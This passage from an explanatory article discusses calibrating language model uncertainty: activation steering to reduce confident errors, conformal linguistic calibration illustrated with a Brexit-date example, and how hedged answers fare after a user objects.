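Confident errors became less common in every model, partly because of better hedging and partly because of more refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors fell by 10.1 points, while wrong answers of all kinds fell by 6.7. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from refusals, and a third from wrong answers that now carried a hedge. The split was similar for Mistral. In Qwen and the larger Llama model, hedging accounted for more than half of the improvement.

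The correlation between expressed doubt and uncertainty in repeated answers rose in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it rose from 0.34 to 0.55. Models can thus express doubt that matches their internal confidence more closely than usual. This still wouldn't help with answers that are consistently wrong.

A control experiment weakens the TriviaQA result. The team also steered Llama 3.1 8B in random directions by the same amount. Confident errors on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random steering and to 19.0% with the chosen direction, so most of the benefit did not depend on the choice of direction. On the other two datasets, random steering produced less than half of the benefit.

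The direction itself transferred well. When Ji and colleagues applied the TriviaQA direction to the other two sets, confident errors fell almost as much as with directions taken from those sets. But all three sets consist of short factual questions, so this is a much easier test than moving from trivia to biographies.

### Changing the claim instead of the hedge

A model can also express doubt by being less specific. Someone who isn't sure a shop closes at six can say "It's probably six" or "It closes in the early evening." *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) automates the second kind of answer by replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true.

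One of their examples is the question "When did Brexit happen?" Suppose a model answers it 20 times, giving 2020 nine times, 2016 six times, 2019 three times and 2018 twice. The method starts with the most common answer and adds the others in order of closeness, so 2019 comes before 2016 even though the model gave it less often. This keeps each group easy to describe. A language model then writes a claim that fits every answer in the group and excludes the rest:

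| Answers in the group | Share of the 20 answers | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.45 | Brexit happened in 2020. |
| 2020, 2019 | 0.60 | Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020. |
| 2020, 2019, 2018 | 0.70 | Brexit happened between 2018 and 2020. |
| 2020, 2019, 2018, 2016 | 1.00 | Brexit happened between 2016 and 2020. |

The method has to calibrate the shares because they measure how often the model gives these answers, which can differ from how often the answers are right. It applies several minimum shares to questions with known answers and checks how often the resulting claims are true. Suppose 70% of claims are true with a minimum share of 0.45, 82% with 0.60 and 91% with 0.70. A developer who wants at least 90% of claims to be true chooses 0.70, and the model's answer is that Brexit happened between 2018 and 2020. The real procedure also leaves a margin for chance, which gives a statistical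 guarantee on the error rate.

A range such as "between 2018 and 2020" avoids the dispute over what "probably" means, because it is either true or false and readers don't need to know the model's habits to understand it. But someone filling in a form needs a single year and would learn more from "probably 2020". A chatbot could say "between 2018 and 2020, probably 2020", but it would then need a calibrated phrase again.

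Jiang and colleagues report that their approach gave a seven-billion-parameter model higher accuracy than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the scoring didn't penalise vague claims, which are easier to get right. A fair comparison would also measure how informative each answer is.

The guarantee applies only to new questions drawn from the same source as the ones used to set the minimum share. On a harder set, the model's repeated answers might agree just as often but be wrong more often, so too many of the claims would be false. The researchers also trained a model to rewrite claims directly. They report that it made longer texts more factual without needing factuality labels from those texts, which suggests that the skill transfers to texts the guarantee may not cover.

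### After the user objects

None of these experiments scored a model's reply to a user who had just questioned its answer. Training on single replies could fail in that case even if it works perfectly on first answers, because the user's objection is evidence about whether the answer is right.

Suppose a trained model says "probably" in 100 first answers and is right in 70 of them, as readers expect. Users object to 7 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, since people sometimes notice errors:

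| What the user does | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the answer | 78 | 63 | 0.81 |
| Objects | 22 | 7 | 0.32 |

If the model replies to every objection with "It's probably Canberra", it still expresses 70% confidence, but the answer is right only 32% of the time. If the model always concedes instead, it abandons seven right answers. The best reply depends on the quality of the objection, and a model trained only on first answers has had no practice judging that.

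The reader-based methods would need the least change to cover such cases. Band and colleagues' simulated reader could read the whole exchange, instead of one paragraph, before forecasting the true answer. The training conversations would have to include both mistaken and well-founded objections, because a model trained on only one kind would learn to always keep its answer or always change it. People would then have to read some of the exchanges, since a simulated reader may interpret "I think" after an objection differently than they do.
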